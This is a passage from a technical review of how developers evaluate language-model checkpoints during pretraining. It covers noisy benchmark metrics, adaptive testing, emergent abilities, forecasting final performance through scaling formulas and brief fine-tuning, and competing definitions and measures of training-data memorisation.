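| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| PIQA (physical commonsense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

The gains are largest in mathematics and programming, where small models solve so few problems that the usual score is mostly noise. Bits per byte can show that a model is getting closer to a correct solution before the model can write one. But a good result does not mean the model can solve the problem, because predicting each step of a solution from the previous steps is easier than producing all of them.

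### Merging checkpoints and adapting the questions

A tester can also average the checkpoints' weights instead of their scores, as the Olmo 3 team did for its larger model. In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) average the weights of several recent checkpoints and test the resulting model, while training continues from the latest unaveraged checkpoint.

The other half of *MaP* is the metric pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem succeeds at least once in 16 attempts 56 per cent of the time, so pass@16 can detect an ability that single attempts mostly miss. Pass@k does not suit multiple-choice questions, where four random guesses among four options include the right answer 68 per cent of the time.

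*MaP* measured how closely the order of the scores followed the order of the checkpoints, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the average correlation over four mathematics and programming benchmarks rose from 0.652 to 0.733 with merging alone, 0.722 with pass@16 alone and 0.808 with both. *MaP* also ranked 12 small models before and after identical fine-tuning. With single answers, half of all pairs swapped places, the rate expected by chance, compared with 23 per cent with pass@16.

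Merging does not always help. With four checkpoints, the correlation on MMLU fell slightly, from 0.248 to 0.200. The measure also counts a real loss of ability as noise, because it is based on the assumption that a model should keep improving. Some swings appear to be real, since *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found them even in smooth probabilities.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, leave the checkpoints alone and change the questions. Their method comes from adaptive exams, in which a student who answers correctly gets a harder question next. It relies on a model of how people, or here language models, answer test questions:

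P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of a correct answer, P, rises with ability. Hofmann and colleagues estimated a and b for each question from the results of 102 existing models. They then tested each checkpoint by repeatedly choosing the question with the highest value of a² × P × (1 − P), which measures how much an answer would reveal about θ. For a question with a = 1, this value is 0.25 when the checkpoint has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly and about 0.05 when it has a 95 per cent chance. Easy questions that are useful early in training therefore become nearly useless later.

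The adaptive method made training curves much steadier across six models and six benchmarks. Hofmann and colleagues added up all the rises and falls in each curve and divided the total by the curve's overall change, so a lower number means a steadier curve. With 50 questions, the adaptive method scored 6.5, compared with 19.1 for ordinary accuracy on random questions. With 500 questions, the figures were 4.9 and 10.2. Most of the improvement came from choosing the questions, since estimating ability from 50 random questions only lowered the number from 19.1 to 15.7.

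Madaan and colleagues had found similar methods from human testing disappointing, possibly because those methods gave every model the same selected questions. The adaptive method also almost never chose mislabelled questions. On HellaSwag, it showed that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was still improving in the last 30 per cent of training, when ordinary accuracy had stopped rising.

The difficulty estimates need regular updates, however. The method cannot rank the difficulty of questions that none of the 102 models could answer, and a stronger model will soon reach those questions. The method may also give two checkpoints different questions, in which case the tester cannot simply count the questions gained and lost.

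### Sudden gains

Sometimes a score stays near chance for most of a training run and then climbs steeply. Researchers first discussed such "emergent" abilities mainly in terms of model size, because small models lacked them and larger ones suddenly had them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 objection that the choice of metric creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model must get all of them right. If the probability of getting each token right is 0.5, the model succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time. At 0.7 it succeeds 3 per cent of the time, and at 0.9, 35 per cent. The probability per token rises by 0.2 at each step, but a tester who counts only fully correct answers would see little change and then a large jump.

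Multiple-choice accuracy also distorts progress because it depends on how the model spreads probability across the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if the three wrong options get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them gets 0.6. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect on ARC Challenge. For about 90 per cent of questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with the computing power used in training. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40 per cent. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

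Yet some jumps remain under smoother metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of 12 benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval and two versions of GSM8K, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. For MMLU and C-Eval, the share of probability on the correct option showed the same threshold. The 2.2 threshold applies only to the tokeniser and training data used in the study, so other developers cannot use it as a target.

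This share of probability is useful here because it depends on the wrong options as well as the right one, although Schaeffer and colleagues criticise it for the same reason. A model that learns to reply with a letter will give all four letters a higher probability, including the correct one, without knowing any more about the subject. A tester has to compare the options to see whether the model has learned to choose between them.

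It is less clear what the models suddenly learned. Madaan and colleagues saw a 13-billion-parameter model's MMLU score jump at about 800 billion tokens, under both accuracy and a smoother metric, but only when the model had to answer by letter. Their smaller models were already improving on the cloze version while the lettered version stayed at chance, as Gu and colleagues also found with OLMo. The jump may therefore come largely from learning to use the letters, after the knowledge had built up gradually. Du and colleagues think the difficulty of the questions is the reason, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Testing easy and hard questions in both formats at the same checkpoints would help separate these explanations. The threshold on GSM8K needs a different check, since its answers are not multiple-choice and Du and colleagues did not apply the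 smoother metrics to it.

The evidence for sudden learning is better for simpler abilities. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 models in which all those with more than one layer changed abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Their ability to use earlier text when predicting later text rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms. The study did not count correct answers, so counting them cannot have caused the jump. The jump also coincided with the formation of "induction heads", parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

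*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) likewise found abrupt gains in the probability of the correct token, at unpredictable times. The overall loss can still fall smoothly if it sums many small jumps that happen at different times. Chance also affects whether a gain looks sudden. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition with different random seeds fell into two groups, one that could handle longer sums and one that mostly could not. Performance seemed to improve smoothly or suddenly with model size, depending on which seeds a researcher used.

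To test whether a jump is real, a developer would need closely spaced checkpoints, a smooth metric that still compares right answers with wrong ones, and separate curves for several seeds. A jump caused by the original metric should flatten into a slope under the smooth one, while a real jump should stay steep in each run, though perhaps at different times. Changing the suspected mechanism would be a stronger test, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* cites an experiment in which altering a model's attention made the transition happen earlier. The developer should not average scores across checkpoints in this kind of study, because averaging over five would turn a jump between two checkpoints into a gradual rise.

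## Predicting the finished model from an unfinished one

A benchmark score describes only the current checkpoint, but a developer deciding whether to continue a run wants to know what the model will be able to do after the rest of pretraining and after post-training. Developers can extrapolate from smaller models that have finished training, or they can put a copy of the unfinished model through a short version of post-training and test the result.

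### Extrapolating from smaller models

In the older way to extrapolate, the developer trains a series of small models with increasing amounts of computing power, then fits one curve relating computing power to loss and another relating loss to benchmark score. The first curve predicts a large model's loss, and the second converts that loss into a predicted score. Meta used this method for Llama 3, measuring loss as the negative log probability of the correct answer and fitting an S-shaped second curve.

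A team at Apple left out the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted the score directly to the computing power, C, measured in arithmetic operations:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, and A and α are constants estimated separately for each benchmark. The formula applies to models trained with the same number of tokens per parameter, here 20. Each tenfold increase in C divides −ln Q by the same factor. If one model answers 20 per cent of the questions correctly and another with ten times the computing power answers 35 per cent, the formula predicts about 50 per cent after the next tenfold increase and 64 per cent after the one after that. Multiple-choice scores need a correction for guessing:

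corrected score = (score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

With four options, a score of 40 per cent therefore counts as 0.2.

Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to the smaller ones and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points across 12 benchmarks. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, but 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

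In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues think the two-step method does worse because an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. That may not be the only reason, since the two-step formulas also fitted the smaller models less closely on average.

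A forecast with an error of 2 points is accurate enough for planning a large run, but not for choosing between two recipes that differ by a point. The forecast also depends on the training data staying the same. Models that Krajewski and colleagues trained only on C4, a collection of web pages, stayed at chance on mathematics and code. The team excluded results less than 5 points above chance as too noisy, so the method cannot forecast an ability that all the smaller models lack.

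A second formula allows for different numbers of parameters, N, and training tokens, D:

−ln Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

Krajewski and colleagues fitted this to finished runs. It looks well suited to a run in progress, where N is fixed and D keeps growing, but a checkpoint saved while the learning rate is still high would probably score below the curve. They also did not test how post-training changes the predictions.

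### Testing a checkpoint after brief fine-tuning

The Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI decided not to extrapolate scores when they developed 801-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion for any one token. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how they trained it on 11.8 trillion tokens in three months. The team stopped two pilot runs at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens and used them only to find problems. Forecasts from small models assume that only scale changes, but this team was changing its data, software and training settings at the same time.

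The team wanted to measure headroom, which is how much a base model will still gain from post-training. Some ways of raising a base model's score reduce headroom. For example, adding fine-tuning examples to the pretraining data too early may bring forward gains that would have come later anyway. Training can also make a model's answers less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning with fewer different attempts to learn from.

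The team mainly evaluated the model by briefly fine-tuning a copy of a checkpoint and testing it while the original run continued. The fine-tuning data contained 6.33 billion tokens, with about 2 billion each of mathematics, science and code and a small amount of instruction following. During two long stretches of pretraining, the base model's average score hardly moved while the score after fine-tuning kept rising.

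| Pretraining tokens so far | Base score | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 to 7 trillion | 60.96 to 60.76 | 65.34 to 66.83 |
| 8.1 to 11.5 trillion | 64.59 to 65.21 | 70.54 to 72.93 |

The two columns come from different sets of benchmarks, 22 for the base model and 13 after fine-tuning, so subtracting one from the other does not give the headroom. The copies also received two passes over the fine-tuning data in the first stretch and one in the second. Only the trend within each column is informative. A developer who saw only the base scores might have stopped the run or changed the recipe for no good reason.

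The gains of 1.49 and 2.39 points are small enough that they could be noise, and the team fine-tuned each checkpoint with only one random seed. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the best and worst checkpoints within a single fine-tuning run typically differed by 3.5 points, more than either gain. But in each stretch, the fine-tuned score rose from every tested checkpoint to the next with one exception, which would be unlikely if the differences were mostly chance.

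Fine-tuning also changed how the checkpoints ranked. The rank correlation between base and fine-tuned scores was 0.80 among 13 checkpoints from the first 7 trillion tokens, but only 0.44 among ten later ones. The checkpoint at step 159,000 had the best base score of its group but came third after fine-tuning, while the one at step 210,000 rose from sixth to first.

However, the checkpoints' age has a rank correlation of 0.96 with their fine-tuned scores in both groups. Taking the latest checkpoint would therefore have been almost as good as fine-tuning all of them. The fine-tuned scores were more useful for showing that pretraining was still worth continuing.

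The team kept the learning rate constant throughout both stretches, which may have hidden some of the improvement in the base scores. Lowering the learning rate on a copy of the model while continuing to train it on ordinary pretraining text would show whether the base scores rise in the same way.

### Learning speed and the best of several formats

A model that does badly after a little fine-tuning may still learn quickly from more. The team therefore tested models repeatedly during fine-tuning on one kind of task and fitted a line to the scores:

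score after N steps = b + k × log10(N / N0)

N0 is the number of steps before the first test, b is the fitted score at that point, and k is the gain from each tenfold increase in fine-tuning. The number of steps needed to reach a target score s is then:

N = N0 × 10^((s − b) / k)

Suppose one model starts at 30 and gains 10 points per tenfold increase in fine-tuning, while another starts at 40 and gains 4. To reach 50, the first needs 100 times the initial amount and the second about 316 times.

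Something similar happened on BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions. After 55 steps, 801-30B-A3B scored 31.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.0. But 801-30B-A3B gained 8.6 points per tenfold increase in steps and Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 3.3, so after 3,485 steps they scored 48.7 and 46.3. *No Second Run* uses this rate of gain to compare different models and leaves applying it to checkpoints of a single run to future work.

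On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, 801-30B-A3B was ahead from the start, scoring 27.0 after 30 steps against Qwen3's 0. This is weaker evidence that it learns better, because it had already been trained on something very similar. The last stage of its pretraining included more than 100 billion tokens of AI agents' work on software tasks. A straight line also fits Qwen3's results poorly, since its score stayed at zero for the first three tests.

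The last measure involves no extra training. The team tested each checkpoint in several formats, with and without solved examples, scoring either the probabilities the model assigned to answers or the answers it wrote, and kept the highest score on each benchmark. The best format for HumanEval's programming problems changed during the training run, so a tester who used only one format could have mistaken a change in how the model responded to that format for a change in ability.

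The highest score across several formats tends to overestimate a checkpoint's true score, as happens when picking the best of many checkpoints. If a checkpoint's true score is 60 in each of three formats and each result has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the highest will be about 61.3 on average. This bias matters less when every checkpoint is tested in the same formats. Using the highest score can reveal an ability that one format misses, but it does not show how much the model would gain from further training.

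### Giving every model the same practice

Some models are also better prepared for a benchmark than others, because their training data contain more material similar to it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned each model on a benchmark's own training questions before testing it, so that all the models had the same preparation. They did this for every combination of 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. For each combination, they used a separate set to choose the best of three learning rates.

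They compared the benchmarks' rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. The average rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it, so two benchmarks agreed on average on about 88 per cent of pairs of models instead of 76. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately before fine-tuning, at 0.55, but reached 0.84 afterwards.

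Zhang and colleagues suggest using the method to choose checkpoints during pretraining. Their evidence for this is indirect, because their models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and differ far more than neighbouring checkpoints do, which makes them easier to rank. In *No Second Run*, six base models whose scores spanned 21 points kept exactly the same order on the general benchmarks after identical fine-tuning. Base scores were a poor guide to the order of the ten later checkpoints of 801-30B-A3B, whose scores spanned only 1.2 points.

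The method is also expensive, many benchmarks have no training questions, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. Developers can fine-tune their own checkpoints, but they still have to decide whether fine-tuning every checkpoint is worth the cost.

### Small changes to the weights

Randomly changing a model's weights might help a developer estimate how much fine-tuning could improve it, because fine-tuning also changes the weights. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) defines a model's solution density as the probability that a random change to its weights raises its score on a task by at least a chosen margin. In the Qwen2.5 models tested, solution density rose with model size. A large model therefore has many improved versions close to its current weights, and further training may find them easily.

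*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) links this density to how much a model's weights can vary while still showing a given behaviour. If the range of suitable weights is wide, a random change is likely to land in it. The study tried 300 random changes at several sizes, kept the 20 best and tested them again on new questions. It found improved versions of 12 of 18 models for GSM8K, but none for the three behaviours with the narrowest ranges.

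A model is tolerant if small changes to its weights do little harm. Tolerance differs from solution density because a model could tolerate almost any small change without being improved by one. Tolerance may affect what a model retains. *TailSFT* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, cites a finding that models whose loss rises little when their weights change can forget less during post-training.

Tolerance can also vary within a single run. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes a checkpoint at which a weight change of size 0.00001 led to many different outputs after 200 more training steps. The loss stayed close to that of the unchanged copy, but the most probable next token differed in 35.7 per cent of cases, as did 16.2 per cent of benchmark answers. This sensitivity does not directly measure quality, because a different answer is not necessarily worse. To test whether solution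 density or tolerance can identify the better of two neighbouring checkpoints, a developer would need to measure both along one run and then fine-tune the same checkpoints, since comparing models of different sizes does not settle the question.

### Does fine-tuning measure the model or the recipe?

A checkpoint's score after fine-tuning depends on the examples, the learning rate and the random seed as well as the base model, so a checkpoint that does well after one recipe might do badly after another. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) compared checkpoints after fine-tuning on two sets of examples and found that longer pretraining made the model's behaviour depend more on the choice of set. With one of the sets, chat models made from late checkpoints did about as well as the one made from the final checkpoint. A developer relying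 on that test would have concluded that late pretraining added little, but the team behind 801-30B-A3B found the opposite with its own recipe and benchmarks.

The objection is stronger when post-training continues with reinforcement learning. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu applied reinforcement learning to versions of a 3-billion-parameter coding model that had received different amounts of fine-tuning. With more fine-tuning, the chance of solving a problem within ten attempts after reinforcement learning fell from 81 to 48 per cent, and versions that scored better beforehand tended to do worse afterwards. Their method trains the model by comparing several of its attempts at the same problem. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of success, eight attempts will all fail 92 per cent of the time, leaving no success to compare with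 the failures. A model whose answers have become very consistent can score well on average and still have such a low chance of success on the problems it has yet to learn.

Two checkpoints can score about the same after fine-tuning and still respond differently to the next stage of training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of an early 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint and trained each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. After identical fine-tuning, the copies were within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. The team then trained all six on the same pairs of better and worse answers. The refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points in the copy last trained on ordinary web text, and by 24 in the copy last trained on safety-related text. The effect nearly disappeared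 when the extra text was a very small fraction of all earlier training, so it may be much weaker in models trained on trillions of tokens.

Zhang and colleagues defend fine-tuning against the objection that the recipe itself produces the rankings. They ranked the base models by perplexity on text from 2025, which could not have been in any model's training data, and compared this with the models' benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. The average τ was 0.78. If the recipe had produced the benchmark rankings, perplexity measured before fine-tuning should not have predicted them so well. This answers the objection for models that differ widely, but it provides little evidence about checkpoints with almost the same loss.

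In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) tested the objection more directly by holding the starting model fixed and varying the recipe. The study covers 18 post-training runs, most of them by different research groups, from two starting models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Duan measured how much each run improved on each competition mathematics problem that its starting model rarely solved. Runs from the same starting model shared a pattern of gains clear enough that a perfect predictor could have reached a correlation of about 0.9 with their average. The correlation between the two starting models' average gains was only 0.25. What post-training improves therefore depends partly on the starting model.

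In the same data, the shared pattern explained only 28 per cent of the variation in a single run's gains for one model and 36 per cent for the other. Random variation in the answers explained another 5 to 7 per cent, and the rest was specific to the run. Some of these run-specific differences should cancel out in an average over many problems, but a developer comparing two close checkpoints after one fine-tuning run each could easily mistake what remains for a difference in headroom.

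Duan also found final scores easier to predict than gains. Measurements made before post-training explained 54 and 58 per cent of the predictable variation in final accuracy, but only 30 and 24 per cent for gains. A good forecast of the final score may therefore mostly reflect what the model could already do. The gains of one existing post-trained model predicted those of a new run better than any of these measurements did. This is a reason to try some post-training instead of relying on the base model's scores.

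The trial should resemble the post-training that the developer plans to use. If that includes reinforcement learning, a trial of brief fine-tuning alone tests only part of the plan. Trials from very early checkpoints also need several seeds. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning from a checkpoint at 4 billion tokens worked with one seed, but with another the model scored only 10 per cent, all of it for using the right answer format. Where a trial of reinforcement learning would take too much compute, *TailSFT* cites evidence that loss on held-out examples and the chance of at least one success in many attempts predict the results of reinforcement learning better than the average score after fine-tuning does.

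## What it means for a model to have memorised a text

A model can do well on every measure of progress and still store parts of its training text, including private details or passages from copyrighted books. Researchers define memorisation in several ways, and a passage can count as memorised under one definition but not another. For example, a model may reproduce a software licence perfectly without depending on any one copy of it, or store a phone number that it almost never produces.

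### Reciting a passage

The most common test is greedy extraction. The tester splits a passage from the training data in two, gives the model the first part and has it continue with the most probable token at each step. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines the second part as extractable if the model reproduces it exactly. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context. Testers often make both parts the same length, such as 32 or 50 tokens.

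Greedy extraction gives only a yes or a no, and most products use random sampling instead. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculate how likely the model is to produce the passage within a given number of attempts, n. If p1 to pk are the probabilities of the k correct tokens:

p = p1 × p2 × … × pk

chance of at least one exact copy in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

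The tester can find p by running the passage through the model once, without generating any text. The table shows the results for a 50-token continuation in which every correct token has the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Whole passage in one attempt | At least once in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 0.001% | 1.4% |

Greedy extraction succeeds in all three cases, because a token with a probability above 0.5 is always the most probable one. But greedy extraction can also miss a passage that users could easily obtain. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B's most probable token was correct for 36 tokens, but the next correct token ranked second. Greedy decoding took the wrong token and never returned to the original text. Random sampling produced the full 50-token continuation 16.2 per cent of the time,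 so a user would need about six attempts on average to obtain it, or 17 for a 95 per cent chance of success.

Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no limit on n or on the acceptable risk. A developer may not mind if a model recites a stock phrase, but a credit card number is a problem even if extracting it takes many attempts, since a thief can check each guess elsewhere.

The choice of measure can change which of two models seems to memorise more. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same sources, one in the ordinary way and one partly by filling gaps in the middle of passages. They counted a 32-token continuation as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent. By that standard, 3,279 passages were extractable from the ordinary model and 2,230 from the other. But when both models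 wrote continuations, the gap-filling model's overlapped slightly more with the originals on average.

Exact matching is also fragile. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) rechecked passages from a published list of text memorised by Pythia models. Between 10 and 20 per cent failed the same 32-token test, although only a small fraction of the tokens differed. Eichin and colleagues think tiny numerical differences between computing set-ups probably caused the failures.

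### The difference made by training on a text

Neither kind of extraction shows whether the model would have produced the passage anyway. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, address this by comparing models that trained on a document, x, with models that did not:

counterfactual memorisation of x = average accuracy on x with x in the training data − average accuracy on x without it

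Accuracy is the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the real text before each one. If models that trained on the document predict 80 per cent of its tokens correctly and models that did not predict 50 per cent, its counterfactual memorisation is the difference, 0.3.

One set of models is enough to measure this for every document in a dataset. For each of three datasets, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of some 2.1 million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. A news text in capital letters scored 0.65, and a report about a particular student's suspension from school scored 0.28. Stock-market notices written from a template scored less than 0.04, because models that had not trained on a particular notice could still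 predict it from similar ones. Some badly formatted texts also scored low, because even the models that had trained on them could not predict them well.

Counterfactual memorisation comes closest to showing whether a model's knowledge of a text is due to one document. But measuring it requires training hundreds of copies of the model, which no developer can do for a large one. It is also an average over many models, so it describes what a training recipe tends to make models memorise rather than what a particular checkpoint contains.

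### Planted secrets

A cheaper way to get a comparison is to plant a secret in the training data. The tester inserts a canary, a distinctive passage such as a sentence with a randomly chosen code, and later ranks every possible code by the probability the model gives it in that sentence. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) defines the secret's exposure as:

exposure = log2(number of possible secrets) − log2(rank of the planted one)

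A six-digit code has a million possible values. If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is 19.9, the maximum. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 10, and if it ranks 500,000th, its exposure is 1. Jagielski (2023) explains in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that a model that has memorised nothing will place the code around the middle of the list on average, with an exposure of about 1. An exposure of 3 from a single canary is weak evidence of memorisation, because one code in eight would rank that high by chance. About one in 1,000 would reach an exposure of 10 by chance.

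Exposure can detect memorisation that extraction misses because, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out, a code can rank first without the model ever producing it under greedy decoding. If the model gives the planted code a probability of 0.00002 and every other code about 0.000001, the planted code has the maximum exposure, but the model would produce it only once in 50,000 attempts on average. The maximum depends on the number of possible secrets. The exposure of a four-digit code can't exceed 13.3, so it isn't directly comparable with that of a six-digit code.

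### Text that is easy to predict

Ordinary passages have no ready-made list of alternatives, and a model can continue many of them without having memorised them. A model that can count in Roman numerals will continue a list of them correctly even if it has never seen that list. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Good morning", which a test based on recall alone would wrongly mark as memorised. According to the paper, a better threshold is how well a model could learn to predict the phrase from the rest of the data.

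Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that a claim of memorisation always needs a comparison with similar text that the model cannot have trained on. One earlier method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence. With Llama 2 13B, it worked as well on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained, as on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The model may still have memorised the Gretzky quotation, but the method can't show that it did.

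Cooper and colleagues set a threshold by calculating the probability of each passage in the comparison text. With 999 comparison passages and an accepted false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a training passage counts as memorised only if its probability is above the tenth-highest in the comparison. They tested this approach on OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training data and 5,000 from afterwards. With 10-token continuations, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54 per cent of the training passages, but the false-positive rate was 1.84 per cent, so chance and predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50-token continuations, the rates fell to 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the single false positive was text that the model had in fact trained on.

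Cooper and colleagues compared each whole book with a newer one by the same author. They first had to remove quotations, because the newer book paired with *The Hunger Games* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was probably in the training data. For Llama 3.1 70B, the probability thresholds for counting a passage as memorised were between 10^−27 and 10^−21. Unseen prose almost never reached them, so a passage could show clear signs of memorisation even if it was far too improbable to appear in practice.

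By this standard the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts a second. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for passages that both pass the comparison and appear within a realistic number of attempts. People testing for privacy risks mostly need the lower figure, while those asking whether the book shaped the model's weights need the higher one.

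### Passages removed from the training data

A more direct test is to delete a passage from the training data and train the model again. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens. They found 151,598 sequences for which the model, given 25 tokens, produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained a new model, which still completed about 40 per cent of them.

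When Liu and colleagues deleted every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the share fell to about 1 per cent. The sequences that survived this stricter filter were more often simple patterns, such as counting, and less often famous quotations. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for a random sample of these and found near-duplicates of every one.

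Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-deletion test with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in a training run that included nine other experiments. They chose 1,000 sequences that a checkpoint of the original model completed, removed all exact copies from the training data and trained a new model on 210 billion tokens. The new model completed 74.4 per cent of the sequences word for word.

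The three-quarters figure does not apply to unseen text in general, because Bordt and Pawelczyk selected sequences that a very similar model already completed. Many of these were software licences or other boilerplate, which exists in many slightly different versions. A model can learn nearly all the wording of a licence that begins "Copyright 2013" from one that begins "Copyright 2014", even though the two are not exact copies.

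The result poses a problem for both kinds of extraction. By the usual definition, the original model had memorised these sequences and the new model had not, because the definition requires the passage to be in the training data. Yet for 744 of the sequences, both models gave the same continuation. Whether a model has memorised a passage therefore depends on how close a copy must be to count as the same text. Cooper and colleagues count near-duplicates as training data and criticise Liu and colleagues for treating sequences as absent when near-duplicates remained. They mostly disagree about what counts as a copy, since Liu and colleagues also attribute many of the completions to near-duplicates.

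The experiment measures counterfactual memorisation almost directly, though it has one model on each side of the comparison instead of hundreds. The original model completed all 1,000 sequences at the checkpoint used to select them, so the exact copies can explain a net difference of at most about 26 percentage points. But a text can have a low counterfactual score even when the model can recite it. If a newspaper article appears on 50 websites with small changes, removing one version will hardly affect the model's ability to recite it.

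Exposure avoids most of this problem because a randomly generated code has no near-duplicates on the web, and the tester can compare it with codes that were not planted. But random codes are unlike most text, so a canary's exposure is a poor guide to how well a model has memorised licences or novels.

Someone can also use near-duplicates to hide a text in training data deliberately. Liu and colleagues took texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent to have been in the training data, and made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. In one variant, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters could recite the original without having trained on an intact copy. A search for long exact matches in the training data would not have found the text.

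### How much a model can store

A model can memorise only a limited amount of text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random data. Random data contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The amount stored grew with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A random six-digit code contains 19.9 bits, so it would take up the capacity of five or six parameters.

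Other estimates are lower, partly because they measure different things. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a figure of about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), models stored that much when they saw each fact 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit per parameter when they saw it 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment with random data on a family of small models and found 0.78 bits per parameter on the dataset sizes tested, which is not an upper limit for the architecture.

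Even at the highest estimate of capacity, a model can store only a small part of its training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store about 25 billion bits, or 3.2 gigabytes. If it would otherwise predict text with a loss of 2 nats per token, storing a passage exactly would take about 2.9 bits per token, and its whole capacity would hold about 8.7 billion tokens. That is 0.15 per cent of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the main stage of Olmo 3's pretraining, and the real share must be smaller because the same weights also have to store grammar, facts and skills. But 8.7 billion tokens is roughly the length of 70,000 novels, so limited capacity does not prevent a model from memorising a particular novel.

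### Memorisation and general ability

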